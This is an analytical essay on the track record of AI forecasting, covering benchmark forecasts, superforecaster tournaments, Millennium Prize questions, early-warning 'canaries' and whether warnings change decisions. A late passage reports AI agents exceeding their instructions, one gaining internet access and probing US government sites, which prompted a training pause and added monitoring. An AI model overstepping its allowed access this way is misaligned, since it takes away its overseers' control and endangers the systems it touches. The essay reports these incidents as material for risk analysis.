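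The results on MATH and MMLU were far outside the range the forecasters thought likely. They had expected the MATH score to take until 2025 to pass 50%, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

Part of the error came from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which could enter any range. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the score would be higher than 50.3% in 2026, and the score reached that level four years before that.

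Google published the 50.3% score on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. A single day's score is a poor measure of a forecast when progress comes in jumps, although the forecasters were still badly wrong about the following months.

Past benchmarks offered a rough base rate for such jumps. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that scores on Lambada, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Developers had also tried very few methods on MATH by 2021, which was a reason to allow for a wide range of results. The commenter acknowledged arguing with hindsight.

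In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts and his reasons for them. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, which Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) puts near the middle of his forecast, at the 41st percentile. The forecasting website Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had correctly listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Because the forecast itself was good, he could find this mistake only by having written down his reasons.

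### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in June 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part and could revise their forecasts until October 31. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

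By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that came true.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
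| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, although Google reached 50.3% at about the time they were making these forecasts. They raised their estimates later in the tournament, but these were still too low.

The experts look better informed on the AI questions, but on the climate questions both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off.

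| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

On all these questions the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

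However, neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. But the no-change rule would have missed all the AI advances in the first table, so a rule can score well on average and still make the errors that matter most to someone preparing for AI.

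The institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the Olympiad result does not show that the participants who feared AI most were right about extinction.

### What one outlier can prove

About one in 43 events that forecasters rate as 2.3% likely should happen. When one does, that is evidence that the forecasters' probabilities were too low, but it does not prove that the forecast was wrong.

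Suppose that, before the Olympiad, an observer thought there was a 20% chance that superforecasters' small probabilities for AI progress were ten times too low, and an 80% chance that those probabilities were right. A gold medal is ten times as likely if its true probability was 23% rather than 2.3%, so the odds that the superforecasters' probabilities were too low move from 1:4 to 10:4. This one event should raise the observer's confidence that they were too low from 20% to 71%. Someone who started with more confidence in the superforecasters would end up less sure.

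The calculation assumes that the observer chose the question before knowing the answer. Someone who searches a whole tournament for a surprise will usually find one. If 38 independent events each have a 2.3% chance, there is a 59% chance that at least one happens.

Even a fixed list of questions needs to be long. If a well-calibrated forecaster rates 50 independent events at 2% each, one should happen on average, but three or more will happen by chance about 8% of the time. A single unlikely event can disprove a forecast only if the forecaster gave it a probability of zero.

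### Why four surprises count for less than four

All four AI outcomes in the tournament surprised the superforecasters, which looks much more damaging than one surprise. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of the separate probabilities:

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 1 in 500

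On this calculation, the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the outcomes are not independent, because the same advances raise scores on many tests. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training set the record on MATH.

At the other extreme, one common factor could drive all four outcomes, and any progress fast enough to win an Olympiad gold would also produce the other three. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The results would be less than four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

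The four results still count against the superforecasters, but multiplying their errors together greatly exaggerates the evidence, much as counting copied signs separately does.

### A survey that came close

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had come to expect rapid progress. The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked 421 of them to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

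| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
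| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open helped many participants. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%.

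SWE-bench scores and public concern rose more slowly than expected. Forecasters thought SWE-bench scores would approach the maximum because companies were training models to do well on that test. Epoch AI found this reasoning sound and could not fully explain the shortfall, since the many models it had tried had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. Public concern rose only slightly, although some participants had expected job losses and safety worries to push it above 5%.

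Participants underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold, whereas threefold growth was at the upper end of what many participants assumed. Even with a better starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The rise in the weapons rating was the closest the survey came to an unlikely outcome, but events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so this one is little evidence about the forecasters' calibration.

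Among the 413 participants ranked in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Three participants were staff of AI Futures Project, which is known for predicting very rapid progress, and they came 10th, 16th and 41st. All three did well on Cybench and public concern. The least accurate forecast was on SWE-bench for the one who came 10th and on RE-Bench for the other two, and in each case they predicted too much progress.

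### What a standing panel has learned

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose electricity forecasts appear in the previous section, has 339 experts (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round of its survey, held from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question asked how long a task AI models could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos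 model, so almost all the progress forecasters expected over eight months had come in under three weeks.

The panel also repeated a question from its first round about AI's impact on society by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale where 8 means the most important technology of a century, like electricity. In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap. Their median date for artificial general intelligence is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

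The following round covered disasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030, the median forecast was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Nobody can check the calibration of these last two forecasts, because they concern a single outcome and scoring rules barely distinguish between such small probabilities.

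### The Millennium Prize question

In its second round, in August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of six famous open problems in mathematics. This has since become the panel's best-known test. The six come from a list of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by 2025.

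The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

The optimists pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and automatic proof checking. One mathematician on the panel replied that gifted school students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others doubted that language models could invent the new concepts they thought a solution would need. Some cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

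Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

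Mayland therefore had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He took the remark seriously and put the chance by 2030 at about twice the panel's median. He suspected that some of the other panelists had not seen the remark.

### How the problem fell

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a smooth fluid flow that develops a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked on it and that the proof passed a check in Lean. The Clay institute poses the problem in four versions, two of which amount to a disproof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the agents proved both of those.

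The solution surprised even OpenAI, which produced it. On September 1 the company had heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it decided to try a new internal model on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher there. The agents finished after about 88 hours, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

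Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI began only after hearing about work that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had done on closely related problems. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its release. The dispute affects who gets credit but hardly changes the forecast, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI extensively.

Hassabis's remark pointed to the right problem and nearly the right date, but the wrong company. A year and a half from January 2025 would have been July 2026, only two months too early. The rumours also pointed to the wrong company. Fortune (2026) reports that, just before the announcement, people expected a Navier–Stokes solution from Anthropic.

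One success does not make such remarks reliable, because the base rate also includes announcements that came to nothing.

### The event and the answer to the question

AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, yet the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". As Mayland read the question, a problem counts as solved only once the Clay institute says so. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), that takes several steps:

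1. A recognised mathematics publication, normally a refereed journal, publishes the solution.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. The institute decides that mathematicians generally accept it.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, a committee of at least three people reports on it.

A positive answer by the end of 2027 therefore required publication by the end of 2025, which is why Mayland's forecast for 2027 was only 2%. The 2% was mainly a forecast about the prize rules, and listing it among the unlikely outcomes that came true would be a mistake. It will probably earn an excellent score, better than a 10% forecast from an expert who may have had a more accurate view of AI.

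The answer for 2030 is still open. A journal would have to publish the proof by the end of 2028, and the committee would need time after the two-year wait. The only earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the money, so it has less reason to publish quickly.

The Clay Mathematics Institute also seems in no hurry. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4 after Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, acknowledged that the institute's rules date from a time when computer checking was far less developed. But it defended the rules' principles, which require mathematicians to understand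 a proof as well as know that it is correct.

The rules also make the panel's 20% hard to interpret. A forecast for 2030 combines two judgements:

P(yes by 2030) = P(AI solves a problem in time) × P(the institute recognises it in time, if AI does)

Three people with very different views of AI could all have answered 20%. Someone who thought recognition was certain would have reached that answer by giving AI a 20% chance of finding the solution. Someone who gave recognition a 50% chance would have needed 40% for AI, and someone who gave it 25% would have needed 80%. Separate questions about the solution and the prize would have revealed these differences.

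Metaculus has asked about the same achievement in several ways, with very different results.

| Question | Forecast | What the 2026 solution means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve one before July 2025? | 1% | Nothing, because the deadline passed without a solution |
| Will AI solve the next one that anyone solves? | 40%, in December 2024 | AI did solve the next one |
| Will anyone solve another before 2028? | 58% | The event happened, but formal recognition may come too late |
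| When will an AI working independently solve one, with the proof in a peer-reviewed journal? | Median of December 2035, in June 2026 | The answer depends on what counts as independent, and on a journal |

The first question comes from *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa. The rest are from Metaculus. The second comes from *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*, and the others are *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028* and *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). The last has the most striking number, a median nine years after the event, but it had only 17 forecasters and the strictest conditions, so quoting it as proof that forecasters expected to wait until 2035 would be misleading.

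The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. In the panel's ninth round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. In the 2025 survey, the question about OpenAI's rating for persuasion was never resolved, because OpenAI stopped rating that danger.

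The wording of a question can also mislead the people who publish the forecasts. One question put to the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The institute reported the answers as the probability that each description would prove correct, and corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake. The two can differ a lot, because a forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

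Forecast records should therefore include both the date an event happened and the date the question was formally answered. The formal answer makes fair scoring possible, but a ministry that wants to know when AI can do original mathematics should use the event date.

### Why memorable surprises mislead

People who discuss AI forecasts tend to remember the MATH result, the Olympiad gold and now Navier–Stokes. Unlikely events that don't happen make no news, so few people remember that Metaculus gave AI a 1% chance of solving a Millennium problem before July 2025 and that, as expected, it didn't.

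Suppose forecasters give each of 200 AI outcomes a 5% chance and are perfectly calibrated. About ten of the outcomes will happen. Someone who writes an article about only those ten can truthfully say that the forecasters gave each a 5% chance, but readers will wrongly conclude that the forecasters were bad at forecasting, because the article leaves out the other 190 or so outcomes, which didn't happen.

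Forecasters may also have erred in the other direction. A 2023 review by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, mentions a study of 64 AI questions that had resolved on Metaculus by July 2021. The study found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Someone who relied on that record might have lowered their forecasts just before the surprises of 2022.

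A fairer count uses lists of questions set before the results were known. Steinhardt's contest, the four AI outcomes from the tournament and the 2025 survey together contain 13 forecasts of AI abilities. The result was above the median forecast in 11 cases, two of them by very little, and below it in the other two. If each result were independent and equally likely to fall above or below the median forecast, 11 or more would fall above it about 1% of the time.

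But results within each set depend on one another, and MATH and MMLU appear in two of the three sets. A very cautious analyst might therefore count each set as a single observation. All three leaned towards faster progress than forecast, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI abilities is real, but weaker than it looks from the list of surprises. It justifies raising forecasts of AI abilities somewhat, but not treating every 2% as 20%.

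## Do early warnings change what people do?

A sign that raises a probability from 1% to 7.5% is useful only if somebody makes a different decision because of it. Whether they should change their decision depends on how much money and effort the response would take and how large a loss it would avoid.

### When a faint sign is enough

Suppose that a response costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event happened. If the event has probability p, the response saves p × L on average, so it is worth paying for when:

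p > C / L

Take an invented finance ministry that fears an AI-run cyberattack could shut down the country's banks. It has three possible responses.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the banks' weak points | £1 million | £500 million | 0.2% |
| Reserve plan with spare payment systems | £50 million | £2 billion | 2.5% |
| One-year halt to AI in banking | £3 billion | £10 billion | 30% |

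Suppose the ministry has a scanner like the one in the first section. One flag raises the probability from 1% to 7.5%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 39%. The study is worthwhile before any flag appears. One flag is enough to justify the reserve plan but far from enough to justify the halt, which needs the second flag.

People who agree about the probability can disagree about the response because they count the costs differently. An official who thinks a halt would drive customers to foreign banks will add that to C and want stronger evidence. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If the ministry could learn much more in a month, it should be more reluctant to order the halt now, unless a month's delay would make the halt useless.

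### Etzioni's four canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affects small birds before it affects people. In AI, a canary is an achievement that someone names in advance as a sign that more advanced AI is near. Naming it in advance guards against hindsight bias and gives people time to agree on a response.

In February 2020, Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI and was sceptical about AI risk, proposed a list of "canaries", or early warning signs of human-level AI, in *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that these signs would appear well before human-level AI did, leaving ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the time, lists four of them.

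| Canary | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Partly there. AI agents run machine-learning experiments, but METR's staff found none of the AI tests that models designed useful |
| Fully self-driving cars | Partly there. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities but cannot drive everywhere |
| AI doctors | Partly there. Chatbots answer many medical questions well, but human doctors remain responsible for nearly all treatment |
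| Limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas | Achieved by 2019 |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The program has to work out what "it" refers to. Vid Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that several systems had exceeded 90% accuracy by 2019. Systems were therefore already doing well on the test before Etzioni named it as a canary, and human-level AI did not follow quickly. Passing the test turned out to be easier than acquiring the common sense it was supposed to measure.

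Etzioni thought that AI would pass the full Turing test too late for that to serve as a warning. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is an easy version of the test, but AI passed it when it had not fully reached three of the four milestones Etzioni called canaries. His reassurance depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities, which is evidently hard to predict.

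*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepted three of the canaries but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if human-level AI is close by the time the canaries collapse, and preparations take many years, people should start preparing before then. It compared Etzioni's position to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has begun to spread.

Under the cost and loss rule, cheap preparations such as safety research are worthwhile even if the event is unlikely, so the reply is right about those. Etzioni's advice to wait for a sign makes more sense for expensive measures.

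### Choosing canaries from a map

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method. They complained that surveys ask experts when advanced AI will arrive but not what would change their minds, so the answers don't tell a government what to watch. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event of interest. Each expert answers from their own field. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of today's methods, for example, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Every limitation then becomes a milestone.
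2. The experts draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B. They can draw separate maps first and merge them in a discussion, with a vote if they cannot agree.
3. They pick the milestones that have many outgoing arrows, or that form a bottleneck on the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

Suppose that better memory would let AI models learn on the job, manage long projects and keep track of a patient's history, while winning at a new board game would lead to nothing else. Because memory leads to three other abilities, it is the canary, or early warning sign, even if the game gets more press coverage.

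Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful mental tasks. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields, but the two researchers drew the map themselves. They found three candidate early warnings: flexible memory, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene (such as another person's intentions), and the ability to represent things in separate, reusable parts, so that a rule learned about one object applies to any other. They expected this last ability to unlock several more, including mathematical reasoning.

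AI models have since learned to reason mathematically, but nobody can say when they learned to represent things in reusable parts. Either that warning sign appeared unnoticed, or the map was wrong to link it to mathematical reasoning. A warning sign is useful only if people can observe it and agree on it, and the method does not ensure that.

The two researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. The method assumes a delay between the canary and the event, but one milestone could quickly lead to the rest. The map could draw attention to the wrong research if it is wrong, and even if it is correct, it could speed up AI by showing developers what to work on. They preferred naming too many canaries to too few, which is sensible if the only response is closer monitoring. They called the method a prototype, and it is still a reasonable proposal with no track record.

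### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

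Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that, over three decades, people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He also called it the challenge that people had most often named as a warning sign (full statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Evidence supports the first part of the claim. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post in which Yudkowsky named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. Earlier in 2024, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems.

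The claim about three decades has less support. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested a similar story earlier. Both stories illustrate how an AI could pursue a harmless goal by catastrophic means, and neither implies that a proof would be a sign that dangerous AI is near.

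Nobody has counted how often people named each possible canary, so the claim that one was named "most often" is plausible but unproven. Memory is unreliable here. Häggström (2026) had planned to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as an early example in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, but found on rereading it that Alexander had written about a different problem, P versus NP.

Even people who thought the proof would be a warning did not expect it so soon. The table combines forecasts that Mowshowitz, Häggström and Williams collected.

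| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician | About October 2026 | An AI-assisted proof around 2050 |
| Superforecasters | Autumn 2026 | 10% chance that anyone solves another Millennium problem by the end of the year |
| Metaculus | Days before the announcement | A proof in 2035 |
| Claude | Shortly before the news | 0.05% chance within 40 days |

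Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

An earlier sign came on October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results at once. One was on a weaker version of the hypothesis, and Alpöge's account of the proof begins with an OpenAI result from that day. Anyone following that line of work would have had about six weeks' notice, but it was easy to overlook among so many results, much like the signs Wohlstetter described before Pearl Harbor.

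### What followed the proof

In the week after the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to above 50%, according to Mowshowitz, who considered this an overreaction. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that technology leaders warned about a loss of human control and called for safety limits.

Institutions did much less. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the Clay Mathematics Institute still hadn't decided in early December who should receive the $1 million prize. Tao testified before a US House subcommittee on December 1, but the hearing was about how AI improves American lives and advances discovery. In the following two weeks, no leading AI company announced a halt because of the proof.

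One reason is that nobody had decided beforehand what to do if this warning sign appeared. The people who identified it had not said which company should stop what, or for how long. People therefore had to argue about what the proof meant and how to respond at the same time.

### Does a proof indicate danger?

Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet fit for a bomb but comes from a process that could make one. He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything a computer can test, including the design of better AI.

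The skill, however, may not extend that far. A model can use a proof checker to test each step immediately, but most of life offers no such check. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tao similarly told the subcommittee that AI excels at tasks with answers that people can check quickly and reliably, but may take dangerous shortcuts on others (*Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, 2026).

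Some people also suggested that the hypothesis was easier than everyone had thought. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, granted this but replied that much more efficient AI methods might then also be easier to find than expected.

People can disagree about how much a mathematical proof in 2026 should raise the estimated chance of dangerously capable AI arriving soon. Suppose someone gives such AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise to 18% if the proof is twice as likely when such AI is near as when it isn't, and to 36% if it is five times as likely. Someone who thinks mathematical skill carries over to AI research will choose a ratio closer to 5, and someone who thinks it is a separate talent will choose a ratio closer to 1.

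Snider accepts that powerful AI is probably close but denies that the proof makes disaster more likely. Claude became a superhuman mathematician before AI could act widely in the world on its own, and it worked on the problem for a long time without, for example, breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Such a model might also be able to do safety research. A commenter replied that this is good news only if the safety problem has a solution.

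The proof is fairly good evidence that AI will soon be very capable at other tasks a computer can check, which make up much of AI research. It does not indicate general danger on its own. Snider's reassurance about Claude's behaviour is weaker evidence, because it rests on one project that went well. In the same year, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions several times.

### A warning that led to a pause

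Those incidents did change what a company did. OpenAI had already planned its responses to some warning signs in its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

Later that month, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It now trains those models without live internet access and can quickly stop a model's output through a central system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all internal use of models with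 access to tools.

The public learned of the pause only around September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it was the second in three months and that OpenAI expected to need more pauses. A few days later, the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar."

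This warning was easier to act on than the Riemann proof. It concerned a specific failure, and the people who saw it had the authority to respond. The response was also short and reversible, so a lower probability of loss was enough to justify it. If an eleven-day pause costs $300 million and would avoid a $10 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 3%. A permanent halt would need a far higher probability.

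Other pressures may have contributed to the pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, public alarm and a shortage of computing power at OpenAI earlier in September. The pause was also a response to something that had already gone wrong, so it does not show that the company would stop because of a weak signal.

The same incidents did not persuade the US government to slow AI down. President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. The disagreement is partly about how likely the harms are, since he considers the fears overblown, and partly about the downsides of slowing down, which for him include losing that lead.

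### Warnings that people don't believe

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures were most often made by leaders who did not believe the analysis they received or did not act on it. Analysts sometimes made the worst mistakes, and the people who collected the information seldom did. Better collection therefore solves only part of the problem, as Ansoff's mentality and power filters also imply.

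Betts saw no easy solution, because always preparing for the worst case would be expensive, and after frequent false alarms leaders would learn to ignore the next one. In spring 1973, Israel mobilised troops because of signs that Egypt might attack, but no attack came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, its leaders responded more slowly, and Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. It is still unclear whether the spring alarm was false, because the mobilisation may have discouraged an attack.

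*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) provides some statistical evidence for this effect. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. They expected a similar tornado to cause between 12% and 29% more deaths where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher.

False alarms can undermine a sensible policy by discouraging cooperation. The finance ministry's scanner gives about 12 false alarms for every real one, and its reserve plan is worthwhile at that rate if the banks keep cooperating. But suppose a tenth of the remaining banks drop out after each false alarm. After 12 false alarms, only 28% are left. If the loss avoided shrinks in proportion, from £2 billion to about £565 million, the plan is worthwhile only when an alarm has more than a 9% chance of being real. The scanner's alarms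 have only a 7.5% chance, so they no longer justify the plan.

The ministry could reduce this problem by stating the probability with each warning. Banks that hear "about 1 in 13" should expect most alarms to be false. They will feel misled if the ministry tells them "an attack is coming" and none happens. The ministry could also start with measures that the banks hardly notice, such as the study, and ask for their cooperation only after a second sign appears.

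### The fate of government foresight units

Another problem for foresight units is that the people they warn control their budgets. The Strategic Futures Group, part of the US National Intelligence Council, wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range report that appeared every four years from 1997. The 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel. Covid-19 arrived three years earlier, and the United States was short of masks and tests.

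The government closed the group in 2025. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that a draft of the next report broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Outsiders cannot judge the first charge because the office did not publish the draft. Any such unit risks the second charge, because questioning a government's assumptions will often conflict with its priorities.

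Other American units have also been closed or ordered to close. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. The office had advised it on science since the 1970s. In March 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to disband its Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition, and to plan a replacement.

A unit that issues early warnings is more likely to influence decisions if someone has to respond to it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, likewise say that AI developers need procedures to ensure that risk assessments affect what the company does. In Finland, the government submits a report on the future once each parliamentary term, and parliament's Committee for the Future prepares a formal response. Ministers can still decide not to act on a warning, but only after discussing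 it in public.
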